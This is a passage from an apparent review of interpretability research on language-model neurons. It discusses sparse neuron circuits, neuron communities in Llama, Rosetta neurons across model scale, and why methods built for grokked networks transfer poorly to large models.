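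Two changes made neurons competitive with autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had often used the MLP's output, where a matrix has already mixed the neurons and the axes have no special meaning. Using the activations just after the nonlinearity made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues also changed how they estimated influence. Before taking gradients, they replaced the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones that give the same output on the given input. With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, so the circuits were about as sparse as the autoencoder ones.

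This is consistent with the finding that many neurons respond to unrelated inputs. A neuron can be one of the few that matter for verb agreement and still do something else in Korean text. Arora and colleagues show that few neurons are needed for a given task, while Bricken and colleagues study what a neuron responds to across all text. The comparison used one set of public autoencoders for Llama, so better ones might give smaller circuits.

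Some neurons have a recognisable role within a task. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues traced 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, in groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of one neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

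*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of up to 128 neurons that recur across prompts. On 10.3% of new prompts, at least one group was both necessary and sufficient for the contribution of one or more layers, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The method can miss groups, so the true share could be higher, but most predictions still lack an explanation of this kind. In a check of the study's gradient-based ranking, 17 of the 28 addition neurons were among the top 40 neurons in layer 18 on addition prompts.

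Circuits can also change after a model has learned a task. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that verb agreement circuits in the Pythia language models need fewer neurons as training continues, though the decline is not steady. In Pythia-1B, reaching 50% on the study's measures took 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. Membership was more stable, since 20 of the 21 neurons at step 18,000 were also in the later set of 41.

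Another approach is to build sparsity into the model. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) did this and found that at most 50 neurons were enough to reach 95% faithfulness on 14 of 15 test prompts, with a median of 12. Bricken and colleagues had concluded that forcing activations to be sparse would not produce clean neurons, and small circuits alone are not enough to show whether they were right.

### Selectivity and scale

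Larger models might have cleaner neurons because they have more neurons, or more mixed ones because they represent more features. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) found evidence of both in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They compared the activations of separately trained models on the same text and looked for "Rosetta neurons", which are pairs of neurons, one from each model, that are each other's closest match by correlation.

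In language models with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the number of Rosetta neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons would have three to five times as many Rosetta neurons, but the share of neurons that are Rosetta neurons would fall by half or more. Untrained networks showed no such trend.

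Rosetta neurons also became more selective as models grew. Dravid and colleagues compared each neuron's output weights with the direction for every word in the vocabulary, and measured how strongly the similarities were concentrated on a few words. This concentration rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and stayed near zero for other neurons. In one test, a single Rosetta neuron identified JavaScript in a mixture of programming languages with an F1 score of 0.98. A comparison neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09.

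Dravid and colleagues describe their selectivity measures as proxies. The word-based measure could easily undervalue neurons like those in layer 18 of Llama, whose output later layers have to convert into a month or a weekday. Matching neurons by correlation can also miss shared algorithms, because two grokked networks with different key frequencies would have nearly uncorrelated neurons even if both use the trigonometric algorithm.

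### What does not carry over

The methods for grokked networks rely on a complete table of inputs, which is not available for a language model. The 10,000 addition prompts cover a small, deliberately chosen part of Llama's possible inputs, so a neuron that is clearly periodic on them may behave differently on other text.

Most language tasks also have no known group structure. A Fourier transform needs inputs with an order or a rule for combining them, and verb agreement and state capitals have no obvious order or rule. Even when a task seems to have a group, the model may not use it. For example, averaging Llama's activations by the final month would combine the sums 2, 14 and 26, which are at different points in a cycle of length 5. If the three sums were equally common, this would shrink a wave of period 5 to about a fifth of its height. Feucht and colleagues avoided the problem by averaging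 activations separately for each sum, before wrapping it to a month.

Llama's architecture also differs from the standard model's. Its gated layers can lower the Fourier concentration of single neurons, as the small GLU experiments showed. The standard model has only one MLP, while layer 18 of Llama is followed by 13 more layers. These later layers can transform its output or compensate for missing neurons, so an analyst has to run the whole model to measure each neuron's effect.
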